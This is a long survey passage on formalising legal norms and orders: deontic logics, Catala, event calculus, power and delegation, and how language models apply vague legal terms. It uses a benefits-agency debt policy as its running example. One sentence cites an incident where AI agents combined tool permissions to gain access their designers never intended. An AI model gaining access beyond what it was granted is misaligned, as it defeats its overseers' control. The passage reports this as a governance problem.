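Chains also have a drawback, which is that they can count a breach as compliance once it has been compensated. Governatori and colleagues discuss a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. If she pays late with 10% interest, she has breached two of the three rules when they are encoded separately, but has complied when they form one chain. They prefer the chain for such contracts. They also encode an Australian ban on unlicensed credit activity as a chain whose second link is a civil penalty of 2,000 units. Under that encoding, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied to a lesser degree, which is not how most regulators would describe it. In the illustration, an agency that collected early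 from ten thousand people and refunded them all would be recorded as compliant, so its software should report each broken link as well as the overall result.

Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to draw all the conclusions in their logic grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. Reasoning in the logic of Ciabattoni and colleagues can be far slower in the worst case.

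### Logic programs, Catala and event-based formalisms

Many rules don't need defeasible deontic logic. A plain logic program, like the one for the British Nationality Act, handles definitions well because each rule states the conditions under which something counts as something else. But it has no built-in concept of duty. In Prolog, "must recover" and "must not recover" are unrelated labels, and a program can derive both without reporting a problem. The encoder has to add any link between them.

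Catala, the programming language for statutes, is built around the way legislation states a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. The programmer attaches each exception to the definition it modifies. In simplified form, and with an extra exception for settlements, the amount in the illustration might look like this:

```
amount to recover
    in general                               the overpayment
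    exception: an officer waived recovery    $0
    exception: the debtor agreed to settle   half the overpayment
```

Catala checks the exceptions first. If none applies, it uses the general rule, and if exactly one applies, it uses that one. If two apply and the programmer has not ranked them, the program stops with an error. Defeasible logic would draw no conclusion and continue, and Prolog would return one amount and then, if asked for another answer, the other. An error is probably the best of these outcomes for a benefits agency, because someone then has to look at the case.

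Catala suits statutes that calculate something, such as a tax or a family allowance. It does not represent duties that people might break, so a program for clause 4 would need "recovery started early" as an input.

Deadlines need another approach, because the three cases above treat the facts as a snapshot, which can give the wrong result. Suppose the agency starts collecting on day 10 and someone runs the rules again on day 30. By then 28 days have passed since the notice, so d2 blocks the ban on starting. Without the ban there is no breach, so the duty to refund disappears even though the agency never paid the refund. The encoder could patch this by recording the start date and comparing it with the date of the notice, but policies with many deadlines need many such patches.

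Event-based formalisms avoid the problem by recording what happened and when. In the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published in 1986, events start and end states of affairs, and a program can work out what was true at any moment. An early start on day 10 would create a duty to refund that lasts until the agency pays, regardless of when someone checks. FLINT's acts create and end duties in a similar way.

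Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, give each norm five parts: its type, the action that triggers it, the action it concerns, a deadline counted from the trigger, and the cost of a breach. Clauses 2 and 4 fit this form easily:

```
clause 2   prohibition   send notice            start recovery   28 days   cost ?
clause 4   obligation    start recovery early   refund            7 days   cost ?
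```

Under the entry for clause 2, an agency that never sends the notice could start collecting at once, because sending the notice triggers the prohibition and this formalism permits everything that no norm prohibits. The encoder needs a further prohibition that applies from the moment the agency finds the overpayment until it sends the notice.

Shams and colleagues assign penalties to violations because they want a software agent to weigh norms against its goals. In their example of earthquake relief, running a hospital earns 25 points and requires a water supply. Failing to stop water distribution after someone detects poison loses 10 points. If stopping the water meant losing the hospital, an agent that maximises its score would keep the water running. A public agency should not trade its legal duties against its goals in this way, but it can still use the triggers and deadlines.

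### Conflicts between norms and later amendments

A person can promise one friend to meet Jones and promise another not to. Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts, because D makes them contradictions. Institutions need a way to decide which norm prevails. Lawyers have long used three maxims: the higher authority prevails over the lower, the later norm over the earlier, and the specific norm over the general. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) builds the preference for specific norms into the logic itself. In defeasible deontic logic, somebody has to apply the maxims and enter the result in the superiority relation. This takes more work, but it produces a ranking that a lawyer can check. It also lets the lawyer decide cases where the maxims disagree, such as when a general rule is later than a specific one.

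Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, automate the ranking for a person who keeps changing her instructions to an AI agent. Karli tells the agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and later she requires it to share her health conditions with her children. The system stores each instruction with the time she gave it. If she has given none, it uses a default, which for sensitive matters such as medical records forbids the agent to act.

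Under that default, the four theorems in the paper settle which statement prevails when both apply:

1. A later permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers the same acts or more.
2. A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers all the acts that were permitted.
3. A prohibition that is narrower than a permission makes an exception to it, whichever came first.
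4. If the two only partly overlap, the prohibition prevails where they overlap, whichever came first.

So the agent may share Karli's records in general and still keep her prescriptions from her husband, whichever instruction she gave first. The theorems also guarantee that the system never concludes that an act is both permitted and not permitted in the same context. This guarantee adds little, because the system counts an act as forbidden exactly when it fails to show that the act is permitted, so the useful content is the order of priority.

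Olson and colleagues tested a chatbot that follows these rules on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering the different kinds of conflict, and it answered every query correctly. All the dialogues concerned one kind of action, sharing someone's likes and dislikes, and the chatbot followed one person's wishes at a time.

The system reduces obligations to permissions, so its rules can restrict what an agent does but cannot require it to act. This makes the system less useful to an institution. Karli's "you must share" only allows the agent to share, and clause 1 of the illustration would likewise allow the agency to recover debts without requiring it to.

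The second theorem may also give the wrong answer for legislation. Suppose the agency decides in March that officers may waive recovery from people in hospital, and in August issues a general rule that officers must not waive recovery. Under the theorem, the August rule cancels the March permission. That seems right for Karli, whose latest statement should usually count, but courts often hold that a later general rule leaves an earlier specific one in force unless the legislature clearly intended to remove it.

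A time stamp also cannot settle which version of clause 1 governs the $180 overpayment from June, before the threshold rose. Once somebody has decided, the encoder can write the period into each defeasible rule:

```
c1a   overpayment made before 1 July, above $150     =>O   recover
c1b   overpayment made on or after 1 July, above $200    =>O   recover
```

These two rules depend on the date of the overpayment, not the date of its discovery, and a lawyer should confirm that this is correct. The encoder also has to distinguish a repeal from an annulment. A repeal normally ends a rule only for the future, so the rule still applies to old cases. If a court annuls a rule, it can be treated as if it had never applied, and the agency may then have to reopen decisions it made under that rule. If maintainers overwrite old rules, the program cannot support work on old cases or reopened decisions.

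A single policy often contains several kinds of norm, so an encoder may well need more than one formalism. The table gives a starting point for each kind.

| Kind of norm | Formalism that suits it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, such as what counts as an overpayment | Logic program | Whether it is safe to treat an unproved fact as false |
| Calculation with exceptions, such as the amount to recover | Catala | Whether two exceptions can apply at once |
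| Duty with exceptions, such as clauses 1 and 3 | Defeasible deontic logic | Who ranked the rules, and on what authority |
| Duty that arises from a breach, such as clause 4 | Defeasible deontic logic with chains | Whether the system still reports the original breach |
| Deadline or waiting period, such as the 28 days in clause 2 | Event-based formalism | What starts the clock, and what applies before it starts |
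| Express permission | Permissive rule in defeasible deontic logic | Whether silence should also count as permission |
| Instructions that one person keeps changing | The priority rules of Olson and colleagues | Whether a later general ban should cancel an earlier specific permission |
| Small set of unconditional duties | Standard deontic logic, as a check for conflicts | Whether any duty depends on a breach or has exceptions |
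| Standard such as "serious hardship" | None of these; a person decides, and the program takes the decision as a fact | Whether the program can tell "no" from "not yet considered" |

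## Representing orders and the authority to give them

The rules in the last section apply to every debt and every officer for as long as the policy is in force. An order is given by one person to another at a particular time, and it binds only if the person giving it has the power to give it. A program that handles clause 5 of the illustration, on team leaders' orders to recover debts, therefore has to check whether each order is binding before drawing any conclusion from it.

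### What a command changes

Suppose a team leader tells an officer, "Recover every debt on this list," and debt 17 is on the list. It seems to follow that the officer should recover debt 17. But logicians usually call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and commands are neither true nor false. So either there is no logic of commands, or validity needs another definition. This is called Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who developed it in 1938.

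Because commands cannot be true, Vranas (2011) offers another definition of validity, based on obedience. An argument made up of commands can count as valid if anyone who obeys the premises necessarily obeys the conclusion. The more usual solution is to reason about the obligation that a command creates. For example, "Recover debt 17" becomes "the officer must recover debt 17", which can be true or false.

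Yamada, in *Logical Dynamics of Commands and Obligations*, gives this solution an exact form. For each pair of an addressee i and an authority j, the logic keeps a set of acceptable possible worlds. When j commands i to do p, the worlds where i does not do p drop out of that pair's set. Since i does p in every world that remains, p is now obligatory:

```
[j commands i to do p]  O(i, j) p
```

The formula means that after the command, i has an obligation to j to do p. It holds as long as p does not mention i's obligations to j. The command does not change physical facts or any other obligations. An officer who refuses the command still has the obligation, which is why the refusal counts as disobedience.

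Commands can require more than they state. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* discusses a man who is told to support his aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody. If a command covers every act necessary to carry it out, he has been commanded to rob. In the illustration, a team leader might tell an officer to have the money in by day 20. She has not mentioned starting early, but the officer can comply only by doing so, which would breach clause 2. A program that checks only the words of the instruction would not detect the breach.

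Yamada assumes that commands have no preconditions, so in this logic any authority can command anything. An institution also needs rules about who may give which orders.

### Power and "counts as"

The philosopher John Searle described constitutive rules with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used this idea to define institutional power. Roughly, a person has the power to bring about Y if, under the institution's rules, some act of theirs counts as bringing Y about. In the illustration, "Recover this debt" counts as an order when a team leader says it to an officer.

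*Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) stores power as a separate fact. In its auction example, raising a hand counts as bidding only for people whom the auctioneer has empowered to bid. This would suit an agency because it could suspend one team leader's power by changing a single fact, without changing the rule about team leaders.

Electronic institutions apply these ideas to software agents with different owners. In *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues connect each outside agent to a "governor", a program that makes sure the agent follows the protocol. Every message includes the sender, the receiver, their roles, the content and the time. The system first records each message as an attempt, and separately records whether it was a legal utterance. Further rules add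 or remove obligations. For example, a buyer that accepts an offer of a car for 1,200 must pay and may not ask to leave the payment stage.

An agency should also distinguish attempts to give an order from valid orders. If it logged only valid orders, it would have no record of the unlawful ones that clause 6 requires officers to report.

### Clause 5 and the order for day 10

In this style, clause 5 of the illustration might become the following rule, with brackets around details that the clause leaves out:

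```
an instruction from x to y to do act a on debt d
    counts as an order
    if x is a team leader when giving it               (issuer, role)
    and y is an officer [in x's team]                  (addressee)
    and a is part of recovering d                      (scope)
    and [no clause forbids a on the day set for it]    (limit)

the order creates    y must do a
this ends when       y has done a, or [x withdraws the order],
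                     or [the expiry date passes]
```

The agency would have to confirm each bracket. If an order has no expiry date, an officer could still be bound by it years after everyone forgot it.

Suppose the agency sends written notice on 1 June. On 10 June a team leader instructs an officer to start recovering the debt the next day, which is day 10. The program checks each condition:

| Condition | Finding | Result |
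|---|---|---|
| Issuer and role | She is a team leader on 10 June | Holds |
| Addressee | He is an officer in her team | Holds |
| Scope | Starting recovery is part of recovering the debt | Holds |
| Limit | Clause 2 forbids starting before 29 June | Fails |

The instruction exceeds the team leader's power, so the program logs it and creates no obligation to start. Strictly speaking, it is not an order, although clause 6 would class it as an unlawful order and determines how the officer should respond. The test uses the date of the act, not the date of the instruction. If she had told him on 10 June to start on 29 June, the order would be valid. "Recover this debt", with no date, could mean a start date within her power or one outside it, so the program should ask her which she meant.

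If the encoder left out the limit, the program would derive both a duty to start on day 10 and a prohibition on starting. It might then settle the conflict with the three maxims for ranking norms, two of which would give the wrong answer. The instruction is later and more specific than clause 2, so ranking by date or specificity would lead the officer to go ahead. Only ranking by authority would protect the debtor. Checking first whether the issuer had the power to give the instruction is safer, because an invalid instruction then never enters the ranking.

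### Norms that govern other norms

A higher norm can limit orders in two ways. It can withhold the power to give an order, so that the order has no effect, or it can forbid people to use a power they have, so that the order takes effect but breaches the higher norm. King's doctoral thesis, *Governing Governance* (2016), similarly distinguishes between human rights charters, which determine what laws a government should make, and legislative procedure, which determines what laws it can make.

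The framework of King and colleagues checks what a lower institution should do. They tested it on a 2006 EU directive that required member states to make communications providers store metadata, such as the time and place of phone calls. The United Kingdom implemented the directive in 2009, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in 2014 for breaching the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

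The difficulty is that the Charter never mentions metadata. The framework therefore passes each obligation up to the level above and uses constitutive rules to redescribe it in more abstract terms:

1. The directive obliges states to oblige providers to store metadata.
2. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data.
3. Storing personal data counts as processing it without consent, if the person has not consented.
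4. Obliging someone to process data without consent counts as unfair data processing.
5. The Charter prohibits unfair data processing.

King and colleagues wrote all three sets of rules as a logic program and ran it on a sequence of 17 invented events involving a user called Ada. The British rules complied with the directive. For example, they required storage for between 12 and 13 months, which is within the directive's range of 6 to 24. The directive violated four of the Charter's prohibitions, on unfair processing, disrespect for privacy, unprotected data and a lack of independent control. After Ada signed a consent form, the violation for unfair processing did not recur but the other three did.

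This agrees with the court, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the encoders took rules 2 to 4 from the court's own judgment. A government checking a draft law before any ruling would have to supply such rules itself, and much of the legal argument would be about them. The framework is more useful for showing which interpretations lead to a violation, and in what circumstances. King's thesis also describes a method for searching for the smallest rule changes that would make a design comply.

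In these terms, clause 2 could prohibit obliging an officer to start early. The day-10 order would then bind the officer, and the program would record a violation by the team leader. The rule for clause 5 above makes the order void instead. That seems the better reading of the policy, because under clause 6 an officer must refuse unlawful orders and can hardly also have a duty to carry them out.

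### Power without ability, and ability without power

The officer may be able to press the button that starts recovery even when the order is void. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models this gap between power and ability with two layers. The operational layer is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for resources and each action uses up or produces tokens. An agent is able to perform an action if the action is assigned to it and the necessary tokens are present. The institutional layer lists everyone's current powers and duties, and rules update the list after each action.

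Their example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them and, once the owner gives the instruction, a duty to do so. The owner may end the arrangement, and if the broker goes bankrupt, a creditor may seize the goods. The model searches every order in which these events can happen and finds three kinds of gap:

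| Gap | In the broker example | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Power that its holder can no longer use | The broker has sold the goods but keeps the power to sell them | A team leader can still order recovery of a debt that someone has paid |
| Duty that its holder can no longer fulfil | The creditor has seized the goods, but the broker must still sell them | An officer must recover a debt that another office has already collected |
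| Ability without power | Bankruptcy ended the broker's power to sell, but he still has the goods | A former team leader's login still works |

None of these gaps requires anyone to break a rule. Each depends on the sequence of events, so a reviewer reading the policy one clause at a time could easily miss it.

Marino and colleagues prove that the two kinds of mismatch need repairs in different layers, provided the repair only takes something away. A power or duty that cannot be used calls for a change to the rules, such as ending the power to sell once the goods are sold. Ability without power calls for a change to operations, because rules never prevent an action in their model. Closing the former team leader's account will therefore lock her out, whereas rewriting clause 5 will not. Repairs that add something, such as giving someone the power to do whatever they are already able to do,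 might legitimise a design error, so Marino and colleagues require a separate justification for them.

The model does not determine whether a sale by the bankrupt broker would transfer ownership, and the authors worked out the repair by hand. A duty also passes the test if its holder could fulfil it in some possible future, even if that future is unlikely.

AI agents make both kinds of mismatch more pressing. Marino and colleagues cite a security incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform, and warn that agents with permission to use certain tools can combine steps to gain access their designers never intended. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an agent has the authority to make an arrest but cannot reach the systems it needs to do so.

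### Delegation, conflicting orders and revocation

A team leader who goes on holiday may want a deputy, or an AI agent, to give orders for her. Clause 5 does not specify whether she can delegate her authority, and the agency has to grant her the power to do so. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists forms of delegation for AI agents. A delegation may be unlimited, or it may cover only certain resources, apply only under certain conditions, expire on a date, need approval from several people, or allow only a fixed number of further delegations. The agency's system therefore has to record who delegated what to whom, and with what limits.

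*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) represents each act of delegation as a link in a graph and requires the authority transferred to stay within the delegator's own. If the team leader may order recovery of debts up to $5,000, she cannot give her deputy authority over a debt of $8,000. To check an order, a program follows the links back to someone who holds the power under the policy. It also needs the dates, since a chain that was complete in June may have a gap in July.

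Orders from two superiors can conflict even if both are valid. In Yamada's example, your boss orders you to attend a conference in São Paulo and your political guru orders you to join a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. The logic labels each obligation with the authority that imposed it, so it represents this as a dilemma in which you can obey either order but not both. If your boss ordered you both to attend the conference and not to attend it, no possible world would satisfy both orders, and the logic would make every act obligatory with respect to your boss. A program that doesn't record who issued each order would produce the same useless result for the original dilemma.

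Rank can settle some conflicts. Ju and Liu (2011), in *Prioritized Imperatives and Normative Conflicts*, describe a private who receives these orders:

- The general orders A and B.
- The colonel forbids A and C.
- The captain orders B and C.

The general outranks the colonel, who outranks the captain, so the private should do A and B but not C. If two issuers have equal rank, or ranks that can't be compared, the conflict stays unresolved. In the illustration, for example, two team leaders might give one officer opposite orders about the same debt. The system needs the rank each issuer held when they gave the order, and the name of someone above both who can decide. Rank should decide only between valid orders, since even the agency's director could not make the day-10 order lawful by repeating it.

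Revocation may end a single order or the power to give many orders. King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, show that revoking a power retroactively can also undo past uses of it. In one of their cases, a parliament makes a rule that people must paint their fences white, and a monarch later cancels it retroactively. Parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules. The cancellation is no longer valid, so the duty to paint returns.

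The same could happen at the agency. Suppose a team leader withdraws a colleague's order in July, and in August the agency finds that the team leader's appointment was never valid. Her withdrawal then had no effect, and the colleague's order still stands. To work this out, the system must link every order and withdrawal to the power used to make it. It must also record two dates for each revocation, the day someone decided it and the day from which it applies.

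Replacing one norm with another can also leave neither in force. In a case based on British tax law, a government votes to drop one tax rule and bring back an older one, but no change may create tax duties retroactively. The model applies the removal but blocks the return of the older rule, so no tax rule is left. An agency replacing one order with another should therefore record both steps as a single change that succeeds or fails as a whole.

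## Finding the terms and choices that a rule cannot settle

The programs sketched so far treat "serious hardship" as a fact that an officer supplies. An encoder has to find the other terms that need this treatment, which policies seldom mark. For example, "written notice" is less definite than "28 days" because it leaves open whether a text message counts, but this is easy to miss until somebody sends one.

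### The settled core and the doubtful margin

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained the difficulty with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, a toy car or a tank displayed as a war memorial is one. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) recounts that Hart called the clear cases the "core of settled meaning" and the others the "penumbra of doubt". He held that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra, because the rule does not determine the result there.

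Better drafting can change which cases are doubtful, but it may create other problems. If the council defines a vehicle as anything with a motor, bicycles are allowed but electric wheelchairs are clearly banned, which few people would want.

A case can be doubtful even if every word in the rule is clear, because people consider the rule's purpose as well as its text. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to keep out unruly pets. The text of this rule forbids a blind customer's trained guide dog, which would not defeat the purpose, and allows a customer's naughty monkey, which would. Both text and purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken the rule.

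### Vague words, deliberate discretion and unforeseen cases

"Serious hardship" is vague because two officers can know everything about a family's finances and still disagree about whether the phrase applies. A term can be vague even when no official interprets the rule. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of a grant holder who must judge whether their own project has made "reasonable progress".

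A sharper definition of hardship would not remove the officer's discretion. Under clause 3 of the illustration, an officer who has found serious hardship "may" waive recovery, so she still has to decide whether to do so. An encoder can't reliably find discretion by looking at past decisions. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of homeless services, predicts what a typical caseworker would decide and counts each departure from that prediction as a use of discretion. But a caseworker also uses discretion when she weighs the alternatives and then makes the usual decision.

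Some cases cause trouble because nobody foresaw them. Suppose a flood stops all post for five weeks after the agency sends its notices. Every word of clause 2 is clear, but on day 28 the program would start collecting from people who have not heard about their debts.

Vagueness, discretion and unforeseen cases need different treatment. A definition or a set of worked examples can reduce vagueness, but using either to remove discretion would change the policy. The agency can do little in advance about unforeseen cases except let staff stop the program.

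Drafters sometimes choose vague wording on purpose, so that a law can adapt or so that politicians can agree on it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguity helps people agree in two large public discussions, and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. An encoder should therefore ask the drafters why a phrase is vague before assuming that the vagueness serves a purpose.

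### Whether code can apply a rule without interpreting it

Philip Leith, who criticised legal logic programming in the 1980s, held that applying a rule is itself interpretation, even when its words are not vague. On this view, a programmer cannot encode the clear core first and leave the rest for later, because deciding that a case is clear is already a legal judgement. *Metis AI* cites an earlier, related point by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that people can make any course of action fit a rule, so what the rule requires depends on a community's practice.

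*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) accepts that every encoding is an interpretation. In some countries only the courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and they do so only for provisions that matter in a dispute before them. Most encoded rules therefore have no official interpretation to check them against.

Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski, who worked on the British Nationality Act program, replied that code can ask a person to decide whether a contested term applies, as that program did with "good character". The program applies the rules to the person's answers to reach a conclusion.

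This works only for terms that the encoder recognises as contested. "Above $200" did not look contested until somebody asked whether separate overpayments count together. Without that question, the program would have applied one reading. Sergot and Kowalski's reply therefore covers "good character", but Leith is right that choosing which questions to ask is already legal work.

In a newer defence of formalisation, Heydari and Leowald accept that open texture may rule out a single correct formalisation of a law, but deny that it rules out formalisation altogether. They argue that much of the law consists of determinate matters such as deadlines and tax calculations, and that where a case needs judgement, a program can still check the form of the argument. In their design, a language model translates the law into a formal language based on Catala, and a separate program checks the result. One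 of their examples is the test for whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because it substantially affects interstate commerce. The program checks that the argument covers all five factors in the right order, but whether the activity is "economic in nature" remains a judgement.

They also argue that court decisions narrow the range of doubtful cases over time, drawing on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must treat an equally fast motor scooter as a vehicle, but not a child's tricycle. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way.

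The argument is convincing for deadlines but weaker for the rest. In Heydari and Leowald's checker, no other factor can save a regulation if the activity is not economic. Yet in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court expressly declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity. The checker could therefore reject an argument that the Court left open, so Leith's objection also applies to the structure of a test.

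Precedent can still leave borderline cases, as "fast enough to endanger pedestrians" does. It also narrows a term only where earlier decisions bind later ones, and an officer's waiver for one family usually does not bind later decisions, so "serious hardship" could be as unclear after a thousand waivers as it was before. Heydari and Leowald have not tested their design against other systems, and they concede that a formal version may encode the wrong rule.

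An agency could still borrow the idea of checking form. Its software might reject a hardship decision until the officer has recorded the debtor's income, dependants and health, which would catch an officer who forgot to ask about one of them. But the policy doesn't list the facts an officer must record, so the agency would have to adopt a list first.

### Three ways to handle "serious hardship"

The agency could ask an officer, replace the phrase with a numerical threshold, or let a language model classify each case. Suppose it has 1,000 debtors, of whom 100 are in serious hardship. At 20 minutes per case, officers would need about 333 hours to review all 1,000, and different officers will sometimes reach different answers on similar files.

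A threshold is much cheaper. Say the agency waives recovery for everyone below a certain income, and this test flags 150 people, of whom 70 are in hardship:

| | In hardship | Not in hardship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the agency waives recovery | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Not flagged, so the agency recovers the debt | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test is right about 890 of the 1,000 people, but a program that never found hardship would be right about 900. The errors are more informative. The test misses 30 of the 100 people in hardship, perhaps because they earn slightly too much to qualify but have high medical bills. It also waives the debts of 80 people who are not in hardship, perhaps because some of them have low incomes but also have savings.

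A higher income limit would catch some of the 30 but add to the 80. A needless waiver loses the agency money it was owed, while a wrongful recovery may leave a family unable to pay its rent. Whoever sets the limit decides how to weigh these errors against each other. If the agency wants a threshold, the policy should state it, so that someone with authority makes that decision openly. Even then, some statutes bar agencies from automating discretion.

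The figures also depend on knowing who is in hardship. To find out, officers would have to assess a sample of debtors without seeing the test result. Where they disagreed, the number of missed cases would be uncertain.

The threshold works better for choosing which cases an officer sees. Reviewing the 150 flagged cases takes 50 hours, and the officer can turn down the 80 that don't need a waiver. The threshold still misses 30 cases that do, and nobody looks at those files. But a false flag now takes 20 minutes of an officer's time instead of wrongly waiving a debt, so the agency can set a higher limit to catch more of the missed cases. It should also let any debtor ask for a review.

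Homeless services use proxies of this kind. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire that turns people's answers about their housing, health and social support into a vulnerability score. More than a thousand communities in North America have used it. Critics object that it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. The scores inform decisions, but caseworkers can depart from them.

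Pokharel and colleagues also tested the third option, a language model. They used real assessments from St. Louis, collected between 2021 and 2024, and ran the models on local machines to keep the data confidential. Each model repeatedly chose which of two households should have priority for scarce transitional housing, and the team combined the choices into a ranking. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official scores. Neither the models nor the scores were good at predicting caseworkers' decisions, and the models were worse. Current models would probably be more consistent, but they could still make the same mistake every time.

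### How well language models agree with people

In the best recent comparison with legal experts, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the materials from an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann with 61 US federal judges. The task was to choose which state's law governed damages for a woman badly injured in a car accident. Nebraska law would give her $750,000 for pain, suffering and similar harm, while the Kansas law in the materials capped this at $250,000.

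Some judges received a precise rule to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others received a standard telling them to choose the state most closely connected with the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived. The judges gave the expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions of the case, and Gemini 3 Pro matched that result.

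This is good evidence of skill in applying the precise rule, but much weaker evidence of skill in applying the standard, because Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, when 46% was expected. Some of them may have used the standard's flexibility to compensate the victim in full. If so, part of the gap between 52% and 100% comes from GPT-5 treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran had given GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case, and it decided more like law students than like judges.

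*Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with court decisions on 16 vague terms in Chinese law. The models read the facts of a case and predicted whether the court had applied the term. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, was right 71% of the time unaided and 75% with a summary of how earlier courts had used the term. But courts had applied the terms in about two thirds of the cases, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 67%. In one case, a man stole from the home of a prostitute he had just paid for sex. The unaided model answered that the place was a "dwelling", but the court held that it was not, because she used it for business.

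The models were better at explaining terms than at applying them. Two legal experts rated model-written explanations 7.2 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with 7.7 for explanations by legal professionals, and found the model-written ones more comprehensive and easier to read.

Agreement between several models can also mislead. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), models from three companies sorted passages of privacy policies into categories, and all three agreed on 78% of the passages. Their agreement with law students who had labelled the same material was only moderate to good (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper warns that agreement among models reflects a clear prompt and a manageable task, not converging expert opinion.

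Other studies compare models with lay people, whose views matter for terms like "reasonable" but who are not legal experts. Nunes and colleagues compared the average judgements of people and newer models about broken rules, and found a median correlation of about 0.91. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for 25 quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half of the people judged what was reasonable, and the others judged what was ideal. The models' answers were broadly similar to the "reasonable" ones but much more uniform. For example, nearly all of the models' answers to the landlord question were 24 hours.

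The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, whereas the median model answer was 90 days. US law sets a removal period of 90 days, so the models' answers may reflect the statute rather than a judgement about what is reasonable.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. The US judge Kevin Newsom has used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" (*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026). *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that answers to such questions change with the phrasing. *Speaking of Language* (2026) finds that leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones, but can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose between yes and no. An agency that asked a model "Is this serious hardship?" would be forcing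 that choice.

### What agreement would show about authority

Suppose a model agreed with experienced officers in 95% of hardship cases. The agency should first check how it did on the cases where officers hesitated, since always answering "no hardship" would already give 90% agreement in the example above. If the model did well on those cases too, it could help the agency decide which files an officer should see first, and it could flag decisions that differ from what most officers would do.

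It still could not waive a debt, because a waiver under clause 3 takes effect through the power that the policy gives officers. A neighbour who correctly guessed every officer's decision would not gain that power. An officer's decision normally stands, even if it is mistaken, until someone with authority overturns it.

An institution could change its rules to give a model this power, where the law permits. High agreement with officers' past decisions would be one reason to consider it, but the agency would have to decide who answers for mistakes and how a debtor can challenge them. It should also check whether those past decisions were good, because a model that matches officers closely will repeat any bias they share.

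### A procedure for sorting terms

Wiles proposes formalising only the law that can be formalised and ought to be executable. The second condition matters because a choice may belong to a person even if a program could predict it. With that in mind, an encoder can sort each term into "compute", "ask for a fact" or "refer for judgement":

1. Mark every word that can change the outcome, including those that look clear.
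2. If the policy gives someone a choice, refer it, even if officers nearly always choose the same way.
3. For the other terms, write some difficult cases and have several people who know the work decide them separately. Allow "I can't tell" as an answer.
4. If they agree, and the system already holds the information they relied on, compute the term.
5. If they agree only after learning a further fact, have the program ask for that fact.
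6. If they still disagree, refer the term, or ask whoever controls the policy to define it and then test it again.
7. Let staff stop any case in which the rule gives a result that nobody intended.

Dong and colleagues offer a way to measure the disagreement in step 3. They ask each reader whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The answers count as 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited and 0.5 if the reader can't say either way. If m is the average, then:

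```
disagreement on one case = 4 × m × (1 − m)
```

An officer's yes or no on hardship works the same way. If four officers all answer yes, m is 1 and the score is 0. If they split three to one, the score is 0.75, and if they split two to two, it is 1. If all four are unsure, m is 0.5 and the score is also 1. To separate these last two cases, Dong and colleagues split the score into doubt within each reader and disagreement between readers. They discuss earlier work by Chen and Zhang, who found that extra context helps with doubt and deliberation helps with disagreement. So if officers are unsure, a fact may be missing (step 5), but if they are confident and disagree, a referral may be needed (step 6).

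The score depends on the cases and the readers, so unanimous answers on ten easy cases are weak evidence that a text is clear. Language models can help by inventing harder cases. Dong and colleagues had models write the cases and answer them in place of readers, and the scores correlated substantially with those from real people in the one field they checked, university rules on speech. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text was failed on texts that sounded decisive but divided readers.

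For the illustration, the sorting might come out like this:

| Term | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
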